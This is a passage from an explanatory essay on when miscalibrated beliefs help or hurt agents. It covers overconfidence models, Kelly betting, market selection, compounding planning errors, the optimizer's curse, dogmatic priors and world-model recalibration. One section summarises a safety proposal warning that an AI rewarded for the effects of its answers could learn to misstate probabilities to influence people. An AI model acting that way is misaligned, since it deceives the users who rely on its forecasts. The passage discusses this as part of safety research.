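Haselton and Nettle call any threshold other than 1 a bias. By that definition, an animal is biased even if it only takes into account that snakes are rare. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best threshold is 9, which is what correct probabilities require. They also define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. Their derivation therefore shows when an animal should act on weak evidence, but not that it should misjudge the probability of a snake.

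Some of Haselton and Buss's evidence concerns judgement itself. In experiments they cite, people judged sounds that grew louder, which usually means the source is approaching, to be closer than fading sounds at the same distance. Haselton and Buss also surveyed 217 students, and women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.96 when men rated other men. They had predicted this gap, reasoning that trusting an uncommitted partner was the more harmful mistake for women in the evolutionary past. But there is no independent measure of men's true commitment, so the gap could also arise because men underrate how much other men avoid it.

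### Overconfidence in contests

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models how a bias spreads through a population of competitors. Two individuals can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without loss. If both do, the stronger one wins the prize and each loses c. Each individual adds a bias k when judging its own strength and judges its rival's strength with a random error. It claims the prize whenever it believes it is stronger. Strategies that gain more become more common.

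In the simplest version, the error is equally likely to be +ε or −ε. The outcome then depends on the ratio of prize to cost:

| Prize ÷ cost | Stable populations |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone overconfident, with k = ε |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mix of overconfident and underconfident individuals; also an unbiased population if the error is small enough |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone underconfident; also a mix of very underconfident and unbiased individuals if the error is moderate |

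When Johnson and Fowler let the errors follow a normal distribution instead, overconfidence prevailed once the prize was worth more than about 0.7 times the cost. An unbiased population was stable at only one exact ratio of prize to cost. Greater uncertainty about rivals also favoured a larger bias.

Overconfidence can help an individual even when the harm from a fight outweighs the value of the prize, because stronger but more cautious rivals sometimes don't claim it. Overconfidence also keeps individuals from giving up contests they would win. Neither benefit comes from bluffing, since rivals can't see how overconfident an individual is.

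However, the rule for making a claim doesn't depend on the value of the prize (r) or the cost of a fight (c). If the prize is worth 4 and a fight costs 1, claiming is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above 25%, even against a rival that is certain to fight. An unbiased individual following the rule gives up whenever it thinks it is weaker than its rival. Overconfidence compensates for this flaw in the rule by leading the individual to claim more often.

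Johnson and Fowler also cite a 2009 review by the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked whether any false beliefs could be biologically adaptive. McKay and Dennett found only one compelling candidate, "positive illusions", which are exaggerated views of one's own abilities, control over events and safety from harm.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution shaped perception to guide useful behaviour, and that what we perceive may not resemble the world at all. He and his colleagues support this view with a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens et al., 2021).

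They compare two strategies for an organism that must choose between sensory signals, each of which could come from several states of the world. An organism following the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state behind each signal and picks the signal whose most probable state has the higher payoff. A "Fitness-only" organism averages the payoff over all the states that could have produced each signal. In their example, the states are three foods:

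| Food | Probability given signal 1 | Probability given signal 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 1 | 8% | 20% | 20 |
| Food 2 | 69% | 20% | 4 |
| Food 3 | 23% | 60% | 3 |
| Average payoff | 5 | 6.6 | |

The Truth organism takes signal 1 to mean food 2, worth 4, and signal 2 to mean food 3, worth 3, so it picks signal 1 and gets 5 on average. The Fitness-only organism picks signal 2 and gets 6.6 on average. Prakash and colleagues prove that the Fitness-only strategy never has a lower expected payoff from its first choice. They also calculate that, with n possible signals and arbitrary payoffs and prior probabilities, the Fitness-only strategy drives the Truth strategy to extinction with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). For ten signals, this minimum is 78%.

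The two strategies' top-ranked signals depend on the same probabilities and payoffs, but the calculation treats these signals as unrelated. The strategies will usually rank the same signal highest if each signal leaves little doubt about the state of the world, or if the states that could produce a signal have similar payoffs.

The names of the strategies are also misleading. Both organisms start with the same correct probabilities, but the Truth organism is overconfident because it then acts as if the most probable state were certain. The Fitness-only organism follows the textbook rule of choosing the best expected outcome. The theorem therefore shows how ignoring uncertainty can worsen results, and it does not support the idea that miscalibrated beliefs help.

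Hoffman's case also rests on simulations of organisms that can perceive only a few categories. Suppose a frog's eggs survive only in moderately salty water. If the frog can perceive only two categories, it does best with "moderate" and "everything else", which groups fresh water with very salty water. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues point out in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022) that the same frog may also need fresh water to find food. If it can't change how it perceives water each time its goal changes, it needs categories that work for both goals.

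Berke and colleagues tested this with simulated organisms that saw 11 quantities of a resource in two colours. Organisms that chose resources with higher payoffs had more offspring, and each offspring inherited its parent's colour scheme with occasional mutations. A scheme counted as truthful if it preserved the order of the quantities by giving all the small ones one colour and all the large ones the other. A truthful scheme came to dominate in 8% of the simulations with one task, in most of those with 200 tasks, and in 97% of those with 2,000. The variety of tasks mattered more than their number, as two tasks were enough to make truthful schemes win every time if the tasks' payoffs overlapped very little.

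In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva proves a general version of this result for perception that stays the same across tasks. Putting two states in the same category increases an organism's average error if its tasks require different responses to them, and otherwise has no effect on that error. If the organism has enough categories, the best scheme therefore keeps every distinction its tasks require and can ignore the rest. A single task may require very few distinctions, which is why Hoffman's simulations favoured untruthful perception. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Accurate Perception* makes the related argument that when environments change, information that seems useless now can raise fitness, at least up to a point.

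The organisms' perception in these simulations became only roughly accurate, and most of them just divided the quantities into a lower and an upper half. Accuracy helped them because they had to use the same perception for many goals. Similarly, the courier model that predicted 13 minutes for every bridge trip failed when the goal changed to meeting a deadline.

### Moving the bias into the decision rule

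A common objection to all these arguments is that the bias can sit in the decision rule while the beliefs stay calibrated. The snake example shows how. With one snake for every nine sticks, a likelihood ratio of 0.18 means that the probability of a snake is

0.1 × 0.18 / (0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9) = 1/51, or about 2%.

If the probability of a snake is P, the expected loss is 50P from staying put and 1 − P from jumping, so a calibrated agent that knows these losses should jump when P is above 1/51. A second agent multiplies the odds of a snake by 50 and jumps only when it believes a snake is more likely than not. Its threshold is also a true probability of 1/51, so it jumps at exactly the same objects, even though it believes a snake is about 50% likely when the true probability is 2%.

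The two agents behave differently once the losses change. If they put on boots that reduce the loss from a bite to 5, the calibrated agent can recalculate and jump only when the chance of a snake is above 1/6. The biased agent still jumps at anything with more than a 2% chance of being a snake. At a 10% chance, its expected loss is 0.9 if it jumps and 0.5 if it stays put. Someone would have to retune its beliefs for every new set of losses.

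The objection also applies to the other examples. An explorer can keep its estimates unbiased and add the bonus when it chooses an action. In Johnson and Fowler's model, an individual that adds k to its estimate of its own strength behaves exactly like an unbiased one that makes a claim unless it thinks it is weaker than its opponent by k or more. The Fitness-only organism already had correct probabilities.

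### When the belief itself must be biased

The objection depends on the agent being able to follow whatever decision rule its goals require. Johnson and Fowler reply that overconfidence gives the same results as a much harder calculation of expected value, and that natural selection may have arrived at overconfidence more easily. This is plausible for animals, but in their model shifting the decision threshold takes as little computation as shifting the belief. Limited computation therefore favours the biased belief only if the decision rule is fixed and the beliefs are easier to change.

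Limited computation is a better argument for coarse beliefs than for biased ones. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) examined every way of grouping four equally likely states into categories. An agent with one bit of information about the state could solve a task perfectly while another with 1.5 bits was right only 75% of the time, because the second agent's grouping merged two states that needed different answers. But adding distinctions to a given grouping never lowered the best achievable score unless points were deducted for information. In one comparison, where a correct answer earned one point, an agent that recognised one of the four states was right 75% of the time and an agent that recognised none was right 50%. The agent that recognised none scored higher overall once the deduction exceeded about 0.31 points per bit. Such an agent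 can still be calibrated, like a forecaster who always states the base rate.

Bias is easier to justify when others can see what an agent believes. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of winning a prize worth 2, and loses 1 by fighting for it whether or not it wins. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2 on average, so a calibrated agent withdraws and gets nothing. Now suppose the agent believes its chance is 80%, and its rival sees this confidence and backs down half the time. The agent fights the rest of the time, so it gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.9 on average. A calibrated agent could do as well by bluffing, but only if the rival can't tell that it is bluffing. Visible confidence may also attract allies, although they may lose trust in an agent whose predictions keep failing.

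Mistaken beliefs can also support cooperation. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes simulated agents whose false beliefs about payoffs lead them to cooperate more than rational, self-interested agents would. These beliefs help the group, even though an agent that switched to accurate beliefs could gain in the short term by exploiting its neighbours.

Confidence may also change how hard an agent tries. Suppose a more confident agent persists longer, so that its chance of success is 0.2 + 0.5b, where b is its confidence. The only calibrated belief is b = 0.4, which gives a 40% chance of success. An agent with 80% confidence is overconfident, because it succeeds only 60% of the time, but it still does better than a calibrated agent. This advantage disappears if the agent can control its effort directly, because it could then persist as long as the overconfident agent and correctly predict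 a 60% chance of success. People may not be able to separate effort from confidence, but a programmer can often set how long a program keeps trying without altering its forecasts.

### Keeping prediction apart from goals

Even a useful bias can do damage elsewhere. An agent that lets its goals influence its predictions may stop simulating futures it doesn't want, or dismiss them as too unlikely to consider, and then be unprepared when one of them happens. The evidence that people do this is mostly anecdotal, but the courier robot example shows how it could happen.

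Suppose wishful thinking lowers the robot's estimate of the chance that the bridge is closed from 0.1 to 0.01. The robot still correctly takes the bridge, but it must also decide whether to spend a minute loading a spare battery that would save 60 minutes if the bridge were closed. It expects the battery to save only 0.6 minutes on average, when the actual average is 6, so it leaves the battery behind and loses an average of 5 minutes a trip. A bias in a decision rule affects only the decisions made by that rule, whereas a bias in a world model can affect every decision that relies on the model. The alternative is to predict all the possible futures as neutrally as possible and use the goal only to choose the next action.

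*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building this separation into AI systems, mainly for safety. If developers reward a system for the effects of its answers, it may learn to influence people instead of informing them. For example, a system rewarded for keeping hikers safe could learn to report a 50% chance of a snake when its best estimate is 2%.

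Their predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the proposal, recommends considering many competing theories and giving more weight to simple ones that fit the data, because relying on a single theory leads to overconfidence. The 2026 version also labels most of the data as claims that somebody made. The predictor then has to explain why a person made a claim, which should make it less likely to imitate them or assume they were right.

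During training, nothing rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Developers may not even choose between versions by checking how their answers turned out in use. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers, but goals and safety limits belong in separate code, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much.

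Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards harm. The strength of the guarantee depends on these arguments about how training is likely to behave. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They also specify what the data labelling must achieve, but don't give a complete method for achieving it.

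A prediction can affect whether it comes true, as when the agent's confidence raised its chance of success. Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if announced, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to give. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the separate code, which must follow explicit criteria that people can inspect.

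## How miscalibration makes an agent fail

When the courier robot chooses between two routes, an error in its beliefs matters only if it changes which route the robot picks. An error too small to change that choice can still lead to much worse results when an agent has to choose how much to stake, plan many steps ahead, search through thousands of plans, or decide whether to gather more information.

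### Betting too much

Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet any fraction of its capital, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If it bets a fraction f on heads, a win multiplies its capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds, the logarithm of its capital grows at an average rate of

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is highest at f = 0.2. In general, an agent that believes the chance of heads is p maximises the growth it expects by betting a fraction 2p − 1 of its capital. This rule is called the Kelly criterion. The table shows how agents with different beliefs do when betting on the same coin.

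| Believed chance of heads | Bet | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | nothing | 0 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0.60 (correct) | 20% | 2.0% |
| 0.65 | 30% | 1.5% |
| 0.70 | 40% | −0.2% |
| 0.80 | 60% | −8.1% |

The agent that believes the probability of heads is 0.8 backs the right side every time, but after 100 rounds with 60 heads it has 2 pence left of its £100. The accurate agent has about £749. An underconfident agent that still favours heads can miss out on growth, but it doesn't lose its capital. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives a rule of thumb for even-odds bets on events with a probability near one half: growth is about 2(edge² − error²), where the edge is the true probability minus 0.5 and the error is the amount by which the agent overestimates that probability. Growth therefore turns negative once the error is larger than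 the edge.

The exact cost of a wrong belief has a simple form. An agent that bets 2p − 1 multiplies its capital by 2p after heads and by 2(1 − p) after tails. If the true chance of heads is q, its growth rate is q ln 2p + (1 − q) ln 2(1 − p). Subtracting this from the growth rate of an agent that believes q gives

lost growth = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For q = 0.6 and p = 0.8 it is 0.105, the gap between the accurate agent's growth rate of 0.020 and the overconfident agent's −0.085. It is also the extra penalty a forecaster should expect for stating p instead of q under the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule in which the penalty is −ln of the probability given to whatever happened. Any inaccuracy in p therefore lowers the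 growth rate of an agent that bets this way, even if the agent still ranks its options correctly.

When the agent bets at fair odds that imply some other distribution, its growth rate is the divergence of the odds from the truth minus the divergence of its own beliefs from the truth. It makes money only if its beliefs are closer to the truth than the odds are. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) bases a test for language models on this result. Five leading models of early 2026 each bet through a season of English Premier League football five times, using past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds. All five lost money on average, from 7.9% of their capital for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs ended with nothing.

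On the bets they placed, all five models had worse log scores than the odds, and 22 runs showed systematic errors about draws and unlikely winners. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% and poor execution added to the losses. Nine runs had no principled way of sizing bets. In seven runs, some of which may be among those nine, the model wrote code for the Kelly criterion but never used it.

Professional gamblers guard against their own errors by betting only a fraction of the amount given by the Kelly criterion. If the agent that believes its chance of winning is 0.8 halves its bets to 30% of its capital, that capital grows by 1.5% a round. Halving an accurate agent's bets reduces its growth only from 2.0% to 1.5%.

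### Whether markets eliminate inaccurate traders

If inaccurate beliefs lose money, we might expect markets to weed out the traders who hold them. Blume and Easley (2006) work through a simple case in *The Market Organism*. In each period, every trader consumes part of its wealth and bets the rest on the possible outcomes, in proportion to the probabilities it gives them. After each outcome, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that outcome. Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses in the same way, so wealth moves towards accurate traders just as a Bayesian's confidence moves towards accurate hypotheses.

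If two traders bet on the 60% coin and save at the same rate, the one who believes the probability is 0.6 gains about 11% a round on the one who believes it is 0.8. If no trader's beliefs are exactly right, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, ends up with nearly all the wealth, and market prices converge to that trader's mistaken beliefs.

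Saving also matters. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

ln(fraction saved) − divergence of its beliefs from the truth,

and prove that any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually vanishes. A trader who believes 0.7 and saves 98% of its wealth each round has an index of −0.043. An accurate trader who saves 95% has an index of −0.051, so the inaccurate one outlasts it.

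*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) shows that when traders are equally patient and choose how much to save, the accurate ones prosper most. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends this result to traders who learn, but shows that it can fail if markets are incomplete, meaning that traders can't bet separately on every possible outcome. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) shows that even complete markets needn't eliminate inaccurate traders. Elimination is certain if either the economy's resources or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded. Otherwise, risk aversion can grow so fast that traders' consumption stays similar however much they disagree.

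*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) gives a better-known exception. Noise traders are investors who trade on mistaken beliefs. In this model, they misjudge how risky an asset is. They can earn higher average returns than rational investors with similar risk aversion, and are likely to end up with most of the wealth, provided their trades don't move prices. The coin example shows how this can happen. If two traders both halve their Kelly bets, the one who believes 0.7 bets 20%, which maximises growth, while the accurate one bets only 10%. Overconfidence offsets the caution, as it offset a flawed decision rule in the contests of the previous section. But a cautious investor may prefer slower growth with less risk, so the noise trader's greater wealth doesn't show that it serves its own goals better.

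Hirshleifer and Luo (2000) argue in *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market* that overconfident traders can do better than rational ones at exploiting the mispricing that noise traders cause. An agent's survival in a market is therefore only weak evidence that its beliefs are calibrated.

### Errors that build up over time

A planner that looks many steps ahead bases each of its model's predictions on the previous one, so small errors at each step can compound into a large one. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives an upper bound on this error.

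Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model never misjudges the probability of any event one step ahead by more than ε. Fix a policy, and let V_h(s) be the total reward it can really expect from state s with h steps left. Let V̂_h(s) be the total that the model predicts. If the model gets the rewards themselves right, then

V̂_h(s) − V_h(s) = Σ P̂(s′) [V̂_{h−1}(s′) − V_{h−1}(s′)] + Σ [P̂(s′) − P(s′)] V_{h−1}(s′),

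where P and P̂ are the real and modelled probabilities of the next state s′, and both sums run over all the possible next states. The first sum averages the errors that remain with one step fewer to go. The other is the new error from this step. It moves at most ε of probability between states whose true values differ by at most h − 1, so it is at most ε(h − 1). Adding up the new errors over H steps gives

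|V̂_H − V_H| ≤ ε(0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2.

With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.45 over 10 steps and 49.5 over 100. The limit grows with the square of the horizon because a longer task has more steps at which the model can be wrong, and each error can affect more later steps. An agent that picks the policy with the highest predicted total loses at most twice this amount, by the same argument that gave the 2e limit for single choices.

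Real errors can come close to the limit. Suppose the courier robot is offered two contracts. One pays £1 a day, but each evening there is a 1% chance that the work breaks the robot for good. Its model puts that chance at zero. The other contract pays 70p a day with no risk.

| Length | Risky contract, predicted | Risky contract, true average | Safe contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | £10 | £9.56 | £7 |
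| 100 days | £100 | £63.40 | £70 |

The robot takes the risky contract for both the 10-day and the 100-day task. This choice is right for 10 days but wrong for 100, even though the robot's one-step error is the same. Making the task ten times longer increased the prediction error more than eightyfold.

The error grows more slowly when the agent can recover from mistakes. If no single step can change the rest of the total by more than c, each new error is at most εc, and the limit becomes εcH. If a breakdown cost the robot only five days' pay, the error over 100 days would be at most £5. Checking the real state and replanning after each step also stops errors in predicted positions from accumulating, but it can't undo a permanent breakdown.

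### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value creates a further error, even when each estimate is unbiased. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the example of three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so someone who takes it at face value should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

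If the courier robot has three routes that all take 20 minutes, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the shortest estimate averages about 17.5 minutes. With 100 such routes, it averages about 12.5. The estimates are right on average across all the routes, but too low on average for the routes the robot picks because they have the shortest estimates. As with calibration in general, the result depends on which predictions someone checks.

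All the routes take 20 minutes, so the robot loses nothing by choosing any of them, even if the trip takes longer than it estimated. The optimizer's curse leads to bad choices when the robot compares an estimate with something of known value, such as a fixed payment for staying at home. It also does so when the robot chooses among estimates of different quality, because the noisiest ones are the most likely to look best.

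The remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose routes in this city take 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If both the true times and the errors follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

20 + w × (estimate − 20), where w = 3² / (3² + σ²),

and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. A familiar route with an estimate of 17 minutes and σ = 1 has w = 0.9, so its corrected time is 17.3 minutes. An unfamiliar route with an estimate of 15 minutes and σ = 6 has w = 0.2, which gives 19. A robot that trusts the raw estimates takes the unfamiliar route and loses 1.7 minutes on average.

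If the agent's prior belief about routes is right, corrected estimates won't disappoint it on average, whichever route it selects, because each estimate is already the expected value given everything the agent has observed. When the estimates are equally noisy and the routes have the same prior, the correction doesn't change their order, so it removes the forecast's bias without changing the agent's choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of the original paper's simulation results, but disappointment was still smaller when the true values of the alternatives were further apart.

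The same effect helps to explain the football bets. An agent bets on the matches where its estimated probability is furthest above the one the odds imply, and those are the matches where its estimate is most likely to be too high. Many models in *KellyBench* found strategies that made money on past seasons but lost money on the new one.

### Planners that exploit their own models

A planner with a learned model is especially prone to this problem because it searches many options. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-rated of 10 equally good plans looks on average 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, and the highest-rated of 1,000 looks 3.2 better. A longer search may find a better plan, but it may also find one that works only in the model. When two chess programs play each other, both sometimes rate their own position as the better one, because each chooses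 moves that lead to positions it overrates.

A learned model's errors are also less random than those in the example, since they tend to be largest for unusual actions, as they were in MuZero. Without something like MuZero's policy prior to restrain it, a planner can find a sequence of strange movements that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

The survey *World Models* (2026) describes another common defence, in which engineers train several neural networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. They do this because a single network tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. A pessimistic planner then gives lower scores to plans on which the networks disagree. Optimism about uncertain plans helps an agent explore, but pessimism is safer when one bad trial could do too much harm. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of uncertainty because networks trained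 on the same data can make the same mistake.

### Stopping the search for information too soon

An agent that feels certain has no reason to check. Suppose the courier robot can spend one minute phoning ahead to ask whether the bridge is open. If it believes that the bridge is closed with probability p, it compares three options:

- taking the bridge, at 10 + 30p minutes;
- taking the road, at 20 minutes;
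- phoning first, at 1 + 10(1 − p) + 20p = 11 + 10p minutes.

Phoning is best whenever p is between 0.05 and 0.9. The true value is 0.1, so the robot should phone and average 12 minutes. A robot that believes p is 0.02 doesn't phone and averages 13 minutes. That belief was harmless when the robot had only two routes to choose from, but it now adds an average of one minute to each trip. A robot that believes p is 0.95 takes the road without phoning and averages 20 minutes. A robot that believes p is 0.5 is also badly calibrated, but it is unsure enough to phone, so it averages 12 minutes, the best possible result.

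The robot that puts the probability at 0.02 takes the bridge every day, so it will notice its mistake. But the one that puts it at 0.95 never goes near the bridge and, like the robot that gave up on shortcut B, gets no evidence that it is wrong.

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of failure in an algorithm that chooses among options using optimistic estimates, much like the upper confidence bounds in the previous section. Recalibrating its predictions made no significant difference on two artificial datasets that fitted its assumptions. On four real datasets, where the assumptions were wrong, recalibration raised the average reward, on one of them from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200. In the cases they examined where only the recalibrated version chose the best option, the original had systematically underestimated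 that option and overestimated the one it chose.

### Dogmatic priors

Even an ideal reasoner can hold a false belief forever. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives each one a starting probability, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but theorists use it as a model of perfect general intelligence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI can behave almost arbitrarily badly if its starting probabilities are unfortunate.

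"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" shows how to construct, for any computable policy π, however foolish, a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow it. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The rest of the weight goes to an ordinary mixture of all computable environments.

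While the agent obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can shift the agent's confidence from one to the other. With the construction's parameter ε set to 0.01, the agent stays about 99% sure that disobedience leads to permanent punishment. Rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, so the expected value of disobeying is below 0.01 even if the ordinary mixture assigns it the maximum value. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

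This AIXI agent learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, and its false belief concerns only actions it never takes, so scoring its predictions against what happened would not reveal the problem. The starting probabilities matter much less in pure forecasting. An equally idealised forecaster makes only a limited number of errors on any yes-or-no sequence generated by a fixed, computable rule, because the next observation arrives whatever it predicted.

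Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore more or adding optimism, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one way to explore. But exploring would ruin the agent in a world where disobedience brings permanent punishment, and the agent can't tell from experience whether it is in that world without taking the risk. The dogmatic prior is an extreme construction, but a milder version arises whenever an agent avoids something because it is too sure the result would be terrible.

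### Rare disasters

Some outcomes are so rare that a model can ignore them and still score well. Suppose the courier robot falls into the river on one bridge crossing in 1,000, and each fall delays it by 10,000 minutes, or about a week. This adds 10 minutes to the bridge's average time, raising it from 13 to about 23 minutes, so the robot should take the road. If its model puts the chance of a fall at zero, the robot will take the bridge and lose about 3 minutes a trip on average.

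The mistake barely changes the Brier score. Stating 0 when the true probability is 0.001 worsens the expected score by 0.001², or one millionth. Stating 0.2 for an ordinary closure when the true probability is 0.1 worsens it by 0.01, or 10,000 times as much, but doesn't affect the choice of route. An agent judged on average loss can't treat a failure rate of one in 1,000 as negligible, though one judged only on how often it succeeds could.

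The logarithmic score is stricter, because its penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is infinite. Similarly, in betting, traders who rule out a possible outcome couldn't survive, so Blume and Easley exclude them from their analysis at the start.

A better scoring rule doesn't supply the missing data, however. After 1,000 crossings, there is still a 37% chance that the robot has never had an accident, and it would take about 3,000 crossings to reach a 95% chance of at least one. Developers of self-driving cars therefore use world models to simulate collisions, sudden braking and bad weather, as *World Models* describes. These simulations can show how the car reacts to a danger but not how often that danger occurs, and their physics may be least reliable in situations that rarely appear in the training data.

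### Recalibrating learned models

If miscalibration makes planning worse, correcting it should help. Malik and colleagues tested this in 2019. Their agent repeatedly acts, collects data, and trains a model that assigns probabilities to possible outcomes. It sets aside some of the data to compare predictions with results. If outcomes fall below the model's 90th percentile only 70% of the time, for example, a second model learns to treat that point as the 70th percentile. The agent then plans with the corrected probabilities.

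In one test, the agent ordered perishable goods for a shop, using sales records for 100 popular items from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. It simulated 5,000 random five-day order plans and placed the first order from the best one. Its loss was the number of items that spoiled plus the number that customers wanted but couldn't buy.

| | Spoiled | Out of stock | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3,148 | 17,358 | 20,506 |
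| Recalibrated model | 7,466 | 9,327 | 16,793 |
| Stocking 1.5 times expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | 25,516 |

The original model led the agent to order too little. Recalibration more than doubled the waste but nearly halved the shortages, cutting the total loss by 18% (the paper's text gives 14%). In Half Cheetah, the simulated running robot, the recalibrated agent reached a reward similar to that of the leading method of the time with about half as much experience. Malik and colleagues acknowledged that an uncalibrated model can still work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

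Small improvements in calibration may not be enough to make an agent more effective. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) tested models that predict where pedestrians will walk and give a region of uncertainty around each prediction. A robot planner used these regions to avoid collisions. It succeeded more often when the model was close to perfectly calibrated, but modest reductions in calibration error made no noticeable difference. More accurate position predictions didn't reliably help either. In one scene, a better-calibrated model gave larger regions of uncertainty, and the planner took a longer path that reached the goal without a collision.

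A model can also lose its calibration when the agent starts to use it. Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average value for a policy, but only if it is calibrated for the situations and actions that this policy produces. Planners look for a different policy, which may lead to situations and actions where the model is poorly calibrated. Their agent therefore recalibrates the model on new data after each round of planning.

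*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) measures how much calibration a model can lose when it is tested on different movements from those used to calibrate it. The data were 192 one-step movements of a real robot arm, along with a trained model's predictions of what the robot's camera would show next. Mittal and Gupta used mostly small movements to calibrate an error margin meant to contain the real result 90% of the time. They then tested it on mostly large movements, for which the model was less accurate. As they increased the difference between the two sets, the share of results inside the margin fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and finally 55.0%, although the model never changed.

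Giving more weight to the calibration examples that resembled the new movements brought the share back to 90.9%. However, it made the 500 calibration examples only as informative as about 73 unweighted ones, and no weighting can help with actions that are missing from the data. The experiment covered single steps and an artificial shift towards larger movements, so it doesn't show how much calibration a real planner would lose or how often its plans would fail as a result.

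Many visual planners predict a single outcome for each candidate plan and follow the plans whose outcomes look closest to the goal. This can favour plans that appear to succeed only because the model is wrong. *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (2026) presents a method that leaves the world model unchanged but converts its prediction into probabilities for where any chosen point on an object will end up. The planner can then prefer a plan that is likely to work over one whose predicted outcome merely looks close to the goal. These probabilities were calibrated on plans that were carried out, which is a more relevant test for a planner than calibration across all the plans it considered.

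## How much accuracy broad competence requires

An agent with a single goal can succeed even if its world model is wrong about almost everything else. An agent that has to do well at many different goals can tolerate fewer errors, and recent theorems limit the errors it can still have. Such an agent must know the probabilities of common events quite precisely, but it can be completely wrong about rare ones.

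### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim of this kind is about regulators, such as thermostats, which keep some quantity steady despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, which means roughly that the two have the same structure. If this were true of agents in general, every successful agent would contain a world model.

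The theorem measures success by entropy, which is how unpredictable the outcome is. As Richens and colleagues point out, the proof shows only that a regulator that minimises entropy has a deterministic policy, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. A constant policy, which takes the same action in every state, is deterministic. Suppose the courier robot always takes the road and delivers every parcel in exactly 20 minutes. The delivery time has zero entropy, so the robot is a perfect regulator. But it takes the road whether the bridge is open or closed, so its designer didn't need to know about the bridge.

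The post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* similarly objects that although an ideal regulator behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then responded to it, it may not do this internally. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general version, in which an observer can describe a regulator as updating beliefs about its environment. They stress that the observer imposes this description from outside and that the attributed model may be trivial.

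### How much a single goal reveals

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much the optimal policy of an agent that maximises a single reward reveals about its environment. They assume an observer who starts by treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal. Learning this gives the observer exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* is the number of actions. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere.

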